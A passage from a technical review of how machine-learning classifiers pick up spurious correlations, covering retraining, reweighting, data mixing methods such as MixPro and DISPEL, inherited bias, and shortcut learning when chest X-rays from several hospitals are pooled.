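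This has limits. Kirichenko and colleagues also built images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label, they could not accurately recover the vehicle from the network's features. Pretraining also mattered greatly on Waterbirds, which is too small to teach a network good features from scratch.

Retraining the last layer does little if the new data has the same imbalance. Earlier research had seemed to show gains even then. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the rare groups from 5% to 100% of the common ones, separately for each training stage and with the total amount of data fixed. Retraining brought significant gains only if its data was better balanced than the first stage's. In the earlier Waterbirds result, the second-stage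 data had come from the validation set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, so the last layer was in effect retrained on a small sample from a distribution without the correlation.

Making groups exactly equal in size may not give the best worst-group accuracy. On MultiNLI, Hill and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) learns a separate weight for each example. This generally raised the weights of rare groups and lowered those of common groups with the spurious correlation. Worst-group accuracy improved without the groups becoming equal.

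Kirichenko and colleagues also tried something closer to mixing. They took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and retrained its last layer on equal numbers of ordinary images and images with the object pasted onto a random background. Accuracy on random backgrounds improved substantially, and accuracy on ordinary images fell only slightly.

A similar mixture did less against reliance on texture. Kirichenko and colleagues report results for networks trained on ImageNet, on a stylised copy of it with the original textures removed, or on both. They measured how often each network went by shape when an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another:

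| Training images | Decisions that follow shape | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| Stylised | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| Both | 34.7% | 74.6% |

Training on the mixture preserved nearly all the accuracy on ordinary images, but also most of the reliance on texture. One possible reason is that texture remains a useful cue in the ordinary images. Another is that stylised images may look so different that the network can tell the two kinds apart, so it could use shape on stylised images and texture on the rest. The figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

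### Holding the model to its original outputs

Another way to use the original model is to penalise the fine-tuned model for departing from it. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) do this in *StarFT* with CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a dog". They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on Waterbirds without training it on Waterbirds images.

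Ordinary caption-based fine-tuning slightly increased the model's reliance on backgrounds. Accuracy fell by 4.4 points on waterbirds on land and 4.9 points on landbirds on water, while the two groups with matching backgrounds gained less than a point each. StarFT adds captions with a misleading detail, such as "in the mountains", drawn from a language model's list of likely spurious features. For each image, it penalises any difference between how the original and fine-tuned models score these captions for the wrong classes. This is meant to let the model learn the new classes without learning more about the backgrounds.

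Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 40.2%, and average accuracy rose to 90.1%. Kim and colleagues report a 14.30-point gain in worst-group accuracy over the original CLIP, which scored 25.9%. The gain over the same caption-based fine-tuning without the penalty is 18.7 points. In-distribution accuracy on ImageNet was 82.9%, compared with 82.6% without the penalty.

StarFT needs no bird photographs or group labels, so comparing it directly with last-layer retraining would be unfair. But the model still misclassifies most of the worst group. The penalty can discourage new reliance on backgrounds, but it does not directly push the model to drop the reliance CLIP already had. The improvement over CLIP may come from learning to recognise objects better on ImageNet. It is also unclear how much the choice of spurious details contributes, since adding them to the captions gave 64.2% average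 accuracy on four ImageNet variants, compared with 63.8% for random words.

More general results also suggest that preserving a pretrained model may not remove a shortcut. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) tinted ImageNet pictures so that the colour was correlated with the label only in the fine-tuning data. Pretrained models were hardly more robust to the loss of this correlation than models trained from scratch with the same in-distribution accuracy. They were much more robust to upside-down pictures, which the fine-tuning data did not contain. The paper also proves that, for a linear classifier, the starting weights affect the final ones only in directions in which the fine-tuning data does not vary. So if the narrow set contains both water and land, it determines how the classifier uses them, regardless of what the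 classifier relied on before.

### New exceptions and repeated ones

In the two-feature model, repeating an exception has the same effect as adding a new one. The model's narrow set has 50 exceptions among 1,000 examples. Counting each exception about seven times would give a pooled *p* of 0.725, the same as adding 1,000 original examples that include 500 new exceptions.

In a network that can memorise, new exceptions should help more than copies of existing ones. Sagawa and colleagues argue that a model relying on the shortcut has to memorise each exception. Once it has memorised a picture, further copies require no more memorisation, but every new exception does. With enough new exceptions, using the bird requires less memorisation than using the shortcut. New exceptions also vary in pose, species and lighting, so whatever they have in common is more likely to be the bird than an accident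 of a few photographs.

The closest test comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, who retrained the last layer on CelebA in three ways, each time with equal numbers from every group:

| Blond men used to retrain the last layer | Had the network already trained on them? | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,387 from the training set | Yes | 80.7% |
| The same 1,387 | No, first stage had no blond men | 89.0% |
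| 182 from the validation set | No | 88.3% |

Fitting the last layer to the 182 new pictures worked better than fitting it to 1,387 pictures the network had already trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that a network represents pictures it has trained on differently from new pictures of the same kind, so a last layer fitted to the former is poorly suited to the test pictures. On Waterbirds, however, the first two methods gave almost the same result (90.2% and 89.9%).

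Experiments with whole networks are consistent with this. When Kirichenko and colleagues built a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird only half the time, ordinary fine-tuning reached 91.9% worst-group accuracy without reweighting. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on 64 hair-colour examples chosen to remove such biases, and it was more robust than one fine-tuned on all of CelebA. So a modest amount of data can be enough if it lacks the correlation.

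None of these experiments compares new exceptions with repeated ones while fine-tuning a whole network on the same total number of examples. The advantage of new data is therefore an inference, and it should be smaller when training stops before the network has memorised the repeats. Izmailov and colleagues found that reweighting beat ordinary training when they stopped early, but they chose the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires labelled exceptions.

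## Mixing when the original data carries the correlation

In the cases so far, the narrow set had the spurious correlation and developers used other data to break it. The large original dataset can have the correlation instead, while developers have collected a few new examples in which, say, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. They then have to decide whether to keep using the original data at all.

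Simply pooling the two datasets achieves little. In the two-feature model, the spurious feature matches the label in 95% of the 10,000 original examples. Adding 100 examples without this correlation raises worst-group accuracy from 32% to 33%. Training on the new examples alone would remove the correlation, but 100 examples may be too few to learn the task.

### Averaging old and new examples

MixPro, which Xue and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, is a compromise. It works on *embeddings*, another name for a network's internal representations. (The paper calls the original data "source" and the new data "target".) The procedure is:

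1. Compute the embedding *f*(*x*) of every original and new example, keeping the network's weights fixed.
2. Pair each original example with a random new example of the same class.
3. Replace each pair with the weighted average (1 − *s*)*f*(*x*_original) + *s* *f*(*x*_new), using the same *s* for all pairs.
4. Train a linear classifier on these averages.

At *s* = 0 the classifier trains only on original data, and at *s* = 1 it trains only on copies of the new examples. For values in between, new data makes up a share *s* of every training point, no matter how few new examples there are.

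Suppose the background matches the label in 95% of the original images and 50% of the new ones, and *s* = 0.5. In half of the pairs, one background matches the label and the other doesn't, so they roughly cancel out. In the other half, either both backgrounds match the label or neither does, and both match 95% of the time. Averaging therefore weakens the correlation but doesn't remove it, and a larger *s* weakens it further.

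Averaging should also make a dataset marker harder to exploit. Every training point contains original and new data in the same proportions, so the classifier never sees a purely original input for which it could learn a separate rule.

### How much weight the new examples should get

Xue and colleagues analyse the choice of *s* in a model much like the two-feature classifier. The spurious feature matches the label with probability *p* in the original data and half the time in the new data. Each input also has many coordinates that contain only noise. The classifier minimises squared error plus a penalty of strength *λ* on large weights. If there are few new examples, the classifier can partly memorise them by their noise and so rely less on the core feature. This risk is measured by *r*, the total noise variance of an input divided by the number of new examples.

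The first version of the paper, *Eliminating Spurious Correlations from Pre-trained Models via Data Mixing* (May 2023), derives an exact formula for the squared error on exceptions when both datasets are very large but the original one is far larger. The formula comes down to

error = (*w*_core − *w*_spur − 1)² + *σ*²*w*_core²

where *σ*² is the variance of the core feature. The two weights are *w*_core = *qB*/*D* and *w*_spur = *qkA*/*D*, with

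- *q* = *λ*/(*λ* + *s*²*r*), which falls as memorising gets easier
- *k* = (1 − *s*)(2*p* − 1), the correlation that remains after averaging
- *A* = *σ*²(1 − *s*)² + *σ*²*qs*² + *λ*
- *B* = (1 − *s*)²(1 − (2*p* − 1)²) + *qs*² + *λ*
- *D* = *AB* + *qB* + *qk*²*A*

For *σ* = 0.5, *λ* = 0.25, *r* = 4 and *p* = 0.95, this gives:

| Weight on new examples (*s*) | Core weight | Spurious weight | Squared error on exceptions | Accuracy on exceptions |
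|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 1.06 | 48% |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 77% |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 94% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.68 | 98% |

As *s* rises, the classifier relies less on the spurious feature, but it also gives less weight to the core feature because it is memorising noise. The error is lowest at about *s* = 0.7. When the correlation is weaker, the original data does less harm and should get more weight, so the best *s* falls to about 0.5 at *p* = 0.9 and 0.1 at *p* = 0.8. The best *s* also falls with more noise or fewer new examples. With a quarter as many new examples, *r* is 16, and the best *s* at *p* = 0.95 is about 0.4. Simulations with 128 new examples matched the formula closely.

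However, *s* = 1 is the best choice in the table for accuracy. In the limit that the formula describes, memorising noise makes the classifier's outputs on new inputs too small but doesn't change their sign, so it increases squared error without affecting accuracy. The formula therefore reasonably explains why the best *s* moves, but it doesn't show that biased data improves accuracy, and evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

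### Results with few new examples

Xue and colleagues tested MixPro on eight datasets with 2 to 16 new examples per class. On average it beat competing methods by 4.3 points with 2 examples per class and by 3.9 points with 4. These averages are only partly evidence about spurious correlations, because the datasets include PACS and Office-Home as well as Waterbirds. In PACS and Office-Home, the main change is in image style, for instance from photographs to sketches.

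The first version of the paper has results for three of the standard worst-group benchmarks. For a cue that appears in every class, its method averages embeddings within each class, as MixPro does (on CivilComments it averages only some of the examples). The comparison is with last-layer retraining on the balanced examples alone:

| Benchmark | Balanced examples per group | Worst-group accuracy, balanced data alone | Worst-group accuracy, averaged with biased data |
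|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10 | 81.8% | 89.4% |
| Waterbirds | Largest available | 91.8% | 92.8% |
| CelebA | 10 | 72.0% | 86.6% |
| CelebA | Largest available | 87.3% | 88.5% |
| CivilComments | 20 | 68.5% | 70.0% |
| CivilComments | Largest available | 70.1% | 71.0% |

With ten balanced examples per group, adding the biased data improved results by 8 points on Waterbirds and 15 on CelebA. With the largest balanced sets it improved them by about one point, and the differences on CivilComments are within the variation between runs. The best *s* changed as the theory predicts. After a preliminary trial on Waterbirds, Xue and colleagues searched for *s* between 0.1 and 0.5 with ten examples per group, and between 0.7 and 1 with the largest set.

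The biased data in these tests came from held-out images that the network had not trained on, so it was not strictly replayed. When both sets came from the network's own training images, the gains with ten examples per group were smaller: from 87.2% to 89.2% on Waterbirds and from 78.2% to 83.1% on CelebA. Waterbirds showed no gain with the largest balanced set. This fits the earlier finding that a network represents its own training images differently from new ones.

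Comparisons with other methods for adapting to a few new examples also suggest that the benefit shrinks quickly as examples are added. On the sketches in PACS, MixPro scored 75.4% with one example per class, against 72.5% for a method that adjusts the network's normalisation layers. With ten examples per class, MixPro scored 79.5% and the other method scored 79.4%.

Averaging the images themselves works less reliably than averaging their embeddings. When Xue and colleagues averaged Waterbirds images pixel by pixel and fine-tuned the whole network, with ten training images per group, worst-group accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 89.2% for averaged embeddings. But whole-network training did well on CelebA, reaching 87.6% with 100 images per group.

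Developers may not be able to keep the original data. A variant of MixPro stores only the average embedding of each class and blends the new examples with that average. This saves space, but the average contains the bias too. If 95% of the waterbirds in the original data are on water, the average waterbird embedding comes mostly from images with water backgrounds.

The original data can also matter before averaging begins. Xue and colleagues found they had to fine-tune one of the networks, a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, on the original data first, because its accuracy would otherwise have been much lower.

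### Creating a missing combination

Averaging within a class cannot supply a combination that neither dataset contains. The first version of the paper proposed DISPEL, which tries to address this by also averaging across classes, so that the spurious feature appears equally in all of them.

Xue and colleagues tested DISPEL on a version of CivilComments from which they had removed every harmless comment that mentioned Black people. A model trained on the rest correctly classified 97.2% of the toxic comments that mentioned Black people but only 17.3% of the harmless ones. DISPEL blended the embeddings of 100 toxic comments that mentioned Black people into those of other comments, both toxic and harmless, while keeping the other comments' labels. After that, neither the mention of Black people nor anything else the 100 comments had in common indicated the label.

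Worst-group accuracy rose to 62.8%, compared with 18.4% for the best baseline, group DRO. Retraining the last layer on equal numbers from the three remaining groups gave 18.2%. Neither dataset worked well alone, as retraining gave 21.8% on the full biased set and 1.8% on the 100 comments. The biased original data was therefore essential here. It contained no harmless comments about Black people, but it had many other harmless comments, which averaging could combine with mentions of Black people.

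The gains were smaller on ImageNet, where Xue and colleagues studied a network that associated lighters with flames. It recognised 76.9% of lighters with a flame and 13.9% of those without. Fine-tuning the whole network after blending flames into images of every class changed these figures to 61.2% and 30.3%. Fine-tuning on images with almost no flames gave 43.6% and 26.4%. They measured these figures on training images because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class.

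Removing the flames could not have taught the network to ignore them, because a feature that never appears in the fine-tuning data keeps the weight it started with, as in the linear classifiers of Cohen-Wang and colleagues. Xue and colleagues found something similar in a small network that had learned to sort tigers and tulips into one class and leopards and tractors into the other. After 400 passes through images of only tigers and leopards, the network still sorted tulips with about 80% accuracy. It lost this ability when the researchers pasted half-images of tulips into images from both classes.

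### Whether inherited bias survives fine-tuning

A model may inherit bias from its pretrained weights even if developers leave the biased data out of fine-tuning. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog images and pretrained a network on the result. They then fine-tuned it on other datasets without the square. Adding the square to test images still caused errors, and it caused more when they had retrained only the last layer instead of the whole network.

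They also tried fine-tuning data in which the square appeared equally often in every class. This corrected the bias when they trained the whole network, but did not completely remove it when they trained only the last layer. Similarly, a network that associated men with old faces was still more likely to judge a man old after the researchers retrained its last layer on equal numbers of young and old men and women.

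Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, studied whole-network fine-tuning in more detail and came to a more optimistic conclusion. They trained one network to recognise gender and three control networks to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned each on 1,024 CelebA images to recognise other attributes, and measured bias as the difference in false positive rate between women and men. The gender network ended up no more biased than the most biased control on 7 of 11 attributes, but more biased on the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes).

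The network was more likely to inherit bias if the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, or harder to see than gender. More fine-tuning images usually reduced the inherited bias. For earrings, the gender network was no more biased than the control after about 512 images, but for eyebags it took about 4,096. However, on a subset of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, with an especially strong link between objects and gender, the gap between the two kinds of network grew when the number of fine-tuning images rose from 1,000 to 10,000. The extra images had the same correlation, so training on them reinforced the network's use of the gender features it had already learned.

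Wang and Russakovsky then changed the make-up of the fine-tuning set. In their natural version of the eyebags task, women made up half of the dataset but only 20% of the people with eyebags. They raised this share by replacing some of the images, while keeping the total at 1,024 and leaving the test set at 20%. Separately, they reached the same shares by reweighting the original images. The table shows the results for MoCo, a network pretrained on unlabelled images. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random person with eyebags than to a random person without them.

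| Women among people with eyebags | AUC, new images | Excess false positives for men, new images | AUC, reweighted | Excess false positives for men, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 points | 0.89 | 45 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points | 0.89 | 34 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points | 0.86 | 17 points |

The first step barely reduced accuracy and the second lowered AUC by about three points, the same pattern as in the two-feature model. The experiment also compared adding new exceptions with giving existing ones heavier weights while training a whole network, which the worst-group benchmarks did not do. Adding new images reduced the bias more than reweighting did, at a similar AUC. The experiment covered only one attribute and one pretrained network, but it supports the inference that new exceptions help more than repeats.

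The results on COCO were less regular. The most accurate network for recognising chairs after fine-tuning on 5,000 images was one pretrained to recognise places. Raising the share of women among the people pictured with chairs from 20% to 40% left its AUC at 0.84 and reduced the gap in false positives from 2.4 points to 0.2. The gap was already small, and other changes in the data did not always produce a corresponding reduction.

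A small change in the mixture also helped when the pretraining data lacked variety. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet on 128 pictures of household objects, mostly from COCO, and tested it on Dollar Street, which contains photographs from homes at many income levels around the world. Increasing the share of Dollar Street pictures in the fine-tuning set from 10% to 20%, or by about 13 pictures, raised accuracy from 8.4% to 21.7%. A network pretrained on more geographically varied images scored 13.1% when fine-tuned with the 10% share.

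Wang and Russakovsky suggest that their conclusion differs from Salman and colleagues' because Salman and colleagues froze most of the network. That seems right for the balanced datasets, where both found that training the whole network could correct the bias. The remaining difference is whether the fine-tuning data contains the spurious feature. If it doesn't, nothing in training counteracts the inherited bias. If it contains the feature with its old correlation, fine-tuning can strengthen the bias. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a chest X-ray classifier that relied on text printed in the corners of the images, which was also correlated with disease in the fine-tuning data. After full fine-tuning, the classifier still relied on the text in 121 of the 123 images where it had done so before.

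### What replay carries over

If fine-tuning on balanced data can overwrite an inherited bias, replaying biased data at the same time may hinder this. Lee, Jung and Moon (2023), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, tested this by training networks on one task after another. In some tasks, half the classes appeared mostly in colour and the other half mostly in greyscale. They measured bias as the share of correctly classified images that the network misclassified after the colour changed.

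When the first task was biased and the second was not, the network carried some of the bias into the second. Methods that protect old knowledge, including replay, mostly carried over more bias than plain fine-tuning, and the amount increased with the strength of the protection. In a sequence of ten tasks, a bias from the first task was still detectable after nine unbiased ones. On CelebA, plain fine-tuning removed the first task's bias, while the protective methods tended to preserve it.

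The effect reverses if the new task is the biased one. In that case, plain fine-tuning spread the most bias to the old task, and methods that protected old knowledge spread less. Replay keeps the network closer to what it learned from the original data, so whether it helps depends on which dataset has the correlation. In a ten-task sequence with varying amounts of bias, replaying 20 stored images per class reduced average bias from 52.0% to 25.5% and raised accuracy from 19.5% to 60.8%, compared with plain fine-tuning. On a sequence of CelebA tasks, replay left accuracy about the same and made no clear difference to bias.

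Biased original data can therefore preserve old abilities and make up for a shortage of new examples, but it can't teach the model that the shortcut fails. Only the balanced examples can do that, and they need enough weight in training to influence what the model learns. Otherwise, replay is likely to preserve the shortcut along with the old abilities.

The two jobs can also be done one after the other. Lee, Jung and Moon first trained with replay, then retrained only the last layer on a small stored set with equal numbers of examples from every group. On the colour tasks, with 20 stored images per class, this reduced the average bias from 25.5% to 17.6% and raised accuracy from 60.8% to 65.0%. On CelebA, the average accuracy gap between groups fell from 37.5 to 30.5 points, and overall accuracy fell by one point. Much of the bias remained in both cases, possibly because the frozen layers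 still contained it. The method also requires group labels for the stored examples.

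## Chest X-rays from a second hospital

Pooling datasets with different label rates can turn a feature that identifies the dataset into a spurious predictor of the label, as in the two-feature classifier. This can happen with chest X-rays because hospitals differ in how many of their patients have a given disease, and their X-rays differ in ways unrelated to disease, such as the scanner or the contrast settings. Compton, Zhang and colleagues measured how often the harm from this shortcut outweighs the benefit of the extra data in *When More is Less* (2023).

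### Adding the second hospital

The X-rays came from four public collections: MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray8 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and PadChest. Each collection has at least 100,000 frontal images and comes from a different hospital. There were nine yes-or-no labels: one for each of seven conditions, such as pneumonia, one for having any of the seven, and one for having no finding.

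For each label, Compton and colleagues fine-tuned a DenseNet-121, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, on one hospital's images. They fine-tuned another copy of the pretrained network on images from that hospital and a second hospital. Four first hospitals, three possible second hospitals and nine labels gave 108 comparisons, each with three training runs per model.

Both models were tested on the same set of new images from both hospitals. The hospital is the possible spurious feature, so the four groups are patients with and without the disease at each hospital.

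Adding images from a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%), even though this test should favour the model trained on both hospitals' images, which had more data. When Compton and colleagues cut the combined dataset to the size of the first hospital's, the share rose to 51%, so part of the benefit in the other cases came from having more images.

Adding X-rays from a second hospital nearly always helped with cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) but rarely with pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that pneumonia is harder to see, so a model benefits more from recognising the hospital. Median worst-group accuracy was only 36% for cardiomegaly and 16% for pneumonia, so many of the classifiers that improved were still poor.

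Choosing the second hospital carefully may help. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) studied intensive-care records and proposed adding data from the hospitals most similar to the first. *Privacy-Preserving Dataset Combination* (2025) tested a similar approach. Adding data from one hospital improved AUC for all but two of the original hospitals, and adding data from two or three improved it for all of them. However, AUC can rise even when results get worse for one group.

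### How pooling creates the shortcut

Oedema, or fluid in the lungs, is a good example because it appears in 26.0% of the CheXpert images but only 1.23% of the PadChest images. In a mixture of 1,000 images from each, 260 of the 272 cases would come from CheXpert.

Suppose a model measures a sign of oedema, *z*, that behaves like the core feature in the two-feature classifier, with mean +1 in patients with oedema, mean −1 in the rest, and variance 1. If the model can identify the hospital, the best rule is to add that hospital's log-odds of oedema to 2*z* and diagnose oedema if the total is positive. The log-odds are −1.05 at CheXpert and −4.39 at PadChest, so the threshold for *z* is 0.52 for a CheXpert patient and 2.19 for a PadChest patient.

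The table gives the calculated accuracy of the best rule on equal numbers of images from the two hospitals:

| Training data | Oedema found, CheXpert | Oedema found, PadChest | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert alone | 68% | 68% | 90% |
| Both, hospital not identifiable | 53% | 53% | 91% |
| Both, hospital identifiable | 68% | 12% | 93% |
| Both, oedema rates equalised at 26% | 68% | 68% | 90% |

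If the hospital is identifiable, adding PadChest raises average accuracy by three points, because the model wrongly diagnoses oedema in fewer of PadChest's many patients without it. But the model now misses 88% of the PadChest patients who have oedema.

Worst-group accuracy falls even if the model cannot identify the hospital. Oedema is rarer in the pooled data than in CheXpert, so the model needs stronger evidence to predict it for any patient.

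The order of the hospitals also matters. A model trained on PadChest alone would already find only 12% of cases, so adding CheXpert could not worsen its performance on its worst group. Compton and colleagues similarly found that, for most diseases, adding a hospital tended to do more harm the lower its disease rate was relative to the first hospital's.

### Evidence that models use the hospital

Comparing changes in accuracy across groups helps show whether a model uses the hospital as a shortcut. A model that does should improve on sick patients where the disease is common and healthy patients where it is rare, and do worse on everyone else. A model that had only become more reluctant to diagnose the disease would do better on healthy patients and worse on sick ones at both hospitals. In 37 of the 47 harmed cases, accuracy rose for the patients the shortcut classifies correctly and fell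 for those it gets wrong. In 44 of them, the worst group was one the shortcut gets wrong.

The hospital was also very easy to identify, as Compton and colleagues showed by training networks on a small square from the centre of each X-ray. Using only 8 by 8 pixels of a 224-by-224 image, a network distinguished MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images with 99.6% accuracy. It identified the exact hospital 73.0% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

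Networks trained only to detect disease had picked up this information too. A linear classifier could identify the hospital almost perfectly from their internal representations, even among hospitals the network had never trained on, but it could identify the disease only 70–80% of the time. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that the hospital information probably comes partly from the datasets' publishers, who shrink the images and adjust their contrast in different ways, leaving characteristic patterns of brightness.

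An earlier experiment provides more direct evidence that differing disease rates cause the problem. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, combined X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai Hospital. The pneumonia rate was 1.2% at the NIH and 34.2% at Mount Sinai, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both hospitals' X-rays reached 0.931 on the combined test set. But when tested on each hospital separately, it did about as well as a network trained on that hospital alone, so the high combined score came largely from telling the hospitals apart.

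They then built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the overall pneumonia rate fixed at 5%. Only the rates at the two hospitals differed. They tested each network on new patients from the same two hospitals and on patients from a third, in Indiana:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
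| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network with equal rates did worst on the familiar hospitals and best on the new one. The Indiana data had only 39 pneumonia cases, so those figures are imprecise, but the pattern holds in both directions.

In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in microscope slides of tissue from two medical centres. They kept the number of training slides fixed and increased the correlation between centre and diagnosis in five steps, from none to complete. Accuracy on an uncorrelated test set generally fell as the correlation grew. They froze the pretrained image models and trained only the layers on top, so the problem isn't limited to fully fine-tuned networks.

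The correlation is strongest when developers add only positive cases. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*. They started with a Canadian breast-screening dataset in which only 149 of 5,997 examinations were suspicious, and added only abnormal cases from two outside collections. AUC on the Canadian test set fell from 0.737 to 0.644 with one collection, 0.640 with the other, and 0.620 with both. A classifier could also identify an image's source almost perfectly, even though all the images had been processed the same way.

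The shortcut may not explain the whole decline. The outside collections contain many obvious cancers, while screening mostly finds subtle signs. Each training batch also had a fixed number of positive cases, so the outside cases replaced Canadian ones.

### Equalising the disease rates

If differing disease rates cause the correlation, equalising them should remove it. Compton and colleagues did this by undersampling, discarding healthy patients' images from the hospital with the lower rate until the two rates matched. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022) prove in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* that, without further knowledge of how the data shifts, no method has a better worst case than undersampling unless the training and test distributions overlap heavily. This guarantee covers only the worst case, so undersampling may not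 help on a particular pair of hospitals.

In practice, the results were mixed:

- Of the 47 cases that mixing had harmed, balancing did better than unbalanced mixing in 45.
- In only 33 of those 45 did the balanced mixture also beat training on a single hospital. So in 14 of the 47 harmed cases, developers would still have done better without the second hospital.
- Of the 61 cases that mixing had helped, balancing did worse than unbalanced mixing in 26.

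One reason balancing can do worse is that it discards data. PadChest has about 1,230 images with oedema, so matching CheXpert's rate would leave only about 4,700 of its 100,000 images. When Compton and colleagues repeated the comparison with balanced and unbalanced datasets of the same size, the share of all cases in which balancing did worse fell from about a quarter to 16%.

Balancing can also leave part of the shortcut in place, as Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*. This can happen when a feature depends on both the disease and the hospital. Suppose disease and one hospital's scanner both brighten the same area of the image. After balancing, the hospital alone no longer predicts disease, but brightness still does. A model that uses brightness will tend to give false alarms at the hospital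 with the brighter scanner and miss cases at the other.

In principle, a model could correct for the scanner. Puli and colleagues give an example with two measurements, one that increases with the spurious feature and one that decreases as the feature increases. Adding the two cancels the spurious feature exactly. But one measurement is noisier, so the most accurate rule for balanced data gives it less weight, and some of the spurious feature remains in the sum.

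This problem arises only if the model can't fully identify the hospital from the image, because otherwise it could adjust for the scanner. Compton and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), and the models for that condition were the worst at identifying the hospital. But they were still right 93% of the time, compared with 99% for the others, so it is unclear how much the theory explains.

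The successes are also hard to interpret, because discarding healthy patients raises the overall disease rate, which makes a model more likely to diagnose disease. In the oedema example, equalising the rates would raise worst-group accuracy from 53% to 68% even if the model could not identify the hospital. Some of the improvement in the 45 cases may therefore be unrelated to the shortcut. Zech and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the overall disease rate at 5%.

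Another option is to keep all the data and correct the model's predictions afterwards. Kina and Petersen (2026) tried this on a different shortcut in chest X-rays in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, so a model can learn to look for the drain. Kina and Petersen adjusted the model's scores separately for patients with and without drains, as if the disease were equally common in both groups.

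Before the adjustment, AUC was 0.995 on cases where the drain suggested the right diagnosis and 0.23 on cases where it suggested the wrong one. Afterwards, AUC was 0.73 on both. The network had evidently learned real signs of the disease as well as the shortcut. In the oedema example, the same kind of correction would raise the share of PadChest cases detected from 12% to 68% without discarding any images.

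This correction requires knowing each patient's group when the model is in use. That is simple if the group is a hospital in the training data, but a new hospital would need its own adjustment. The correction also mainly changes how patients in different groups rank against each other, so it does little to improve the ranking of patients within one hospital.

### Making the hospitals harder to tell apart

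Developers can also try to remove the traces each hospital leaves in the data, without changing the disease rates. Carretero and colleagues tested ComBat, a standard statistical method that adjusts for differences between hospitals in the average and spread of each feature. ComBat lowered their overall score, which combines accuracy at all five levels of correlation, in 34 of 48 configurations. They suggest that it may remove useful medical information along with the hospital traces.

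Results with colour adjustment are more encouraging but less direct. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, trained networks on eye photographs from one dataset and tested them on others. Random changes to colour and brightness during training raised average AUC from 0.702 to 0.754, and converting all the images to a common colour scale had almost the same effect. Pooling two datasets and testing on a third gave 0.695, no better than training on one. On a fourth dataset, every version did about as well as chance. Rahman and colleagues made the colour changes with only one training dataset at a time, so the results don't show whether these changes would stop a network from learning a shortcut when datasets are mixed.

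*HarMoE* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a small module to the network for each dataset, to store what is specific to that dataset. Most of the network is shared and trains on all 873,000 images pooled from the same four X-ray collections, while each module trains only on its own dataset's images. A penalty discourages the modules from duplicating the shared part, and developers discard the modules after training.

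HarMoE improved AUC by 2.9 to 4.6 points over strong earlier models on three datasets from outside its training data. This suggests pooling can work with suitable precautions. But the earlier models mostly trained on one hospital's data, so part of the gain may come from HarMoE's extra images and labels.

### Training on one dataset at a time

Another approach is to train on the datasets in separate stages. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) propose this in *From Fake to Real*, which appeared at the computer-vision conference ECCV in 2024. Their added data are artificial images from the image generator Stable Diffusion, which can produce rare combinations on request.

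Simply adding these images to the real ones creates a new shortcut. Equalising the four groups in Waterbirds, for example, would take 3,442 artificial waterbirds on land. The background alone would no longer predict the bird in the combined dataset, but every artificial image with a land background would show a waterbird, while 98% of the real ones show a landbird. A model that recognised artificial images could therefore still use the background to predict the bird.

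Qraitem and colleagues prove that no choice of artificial images can fully remove this problem if the real and artificial images are distinguishable. The real images keep their original correlation no matter how many artificial ones developers add.

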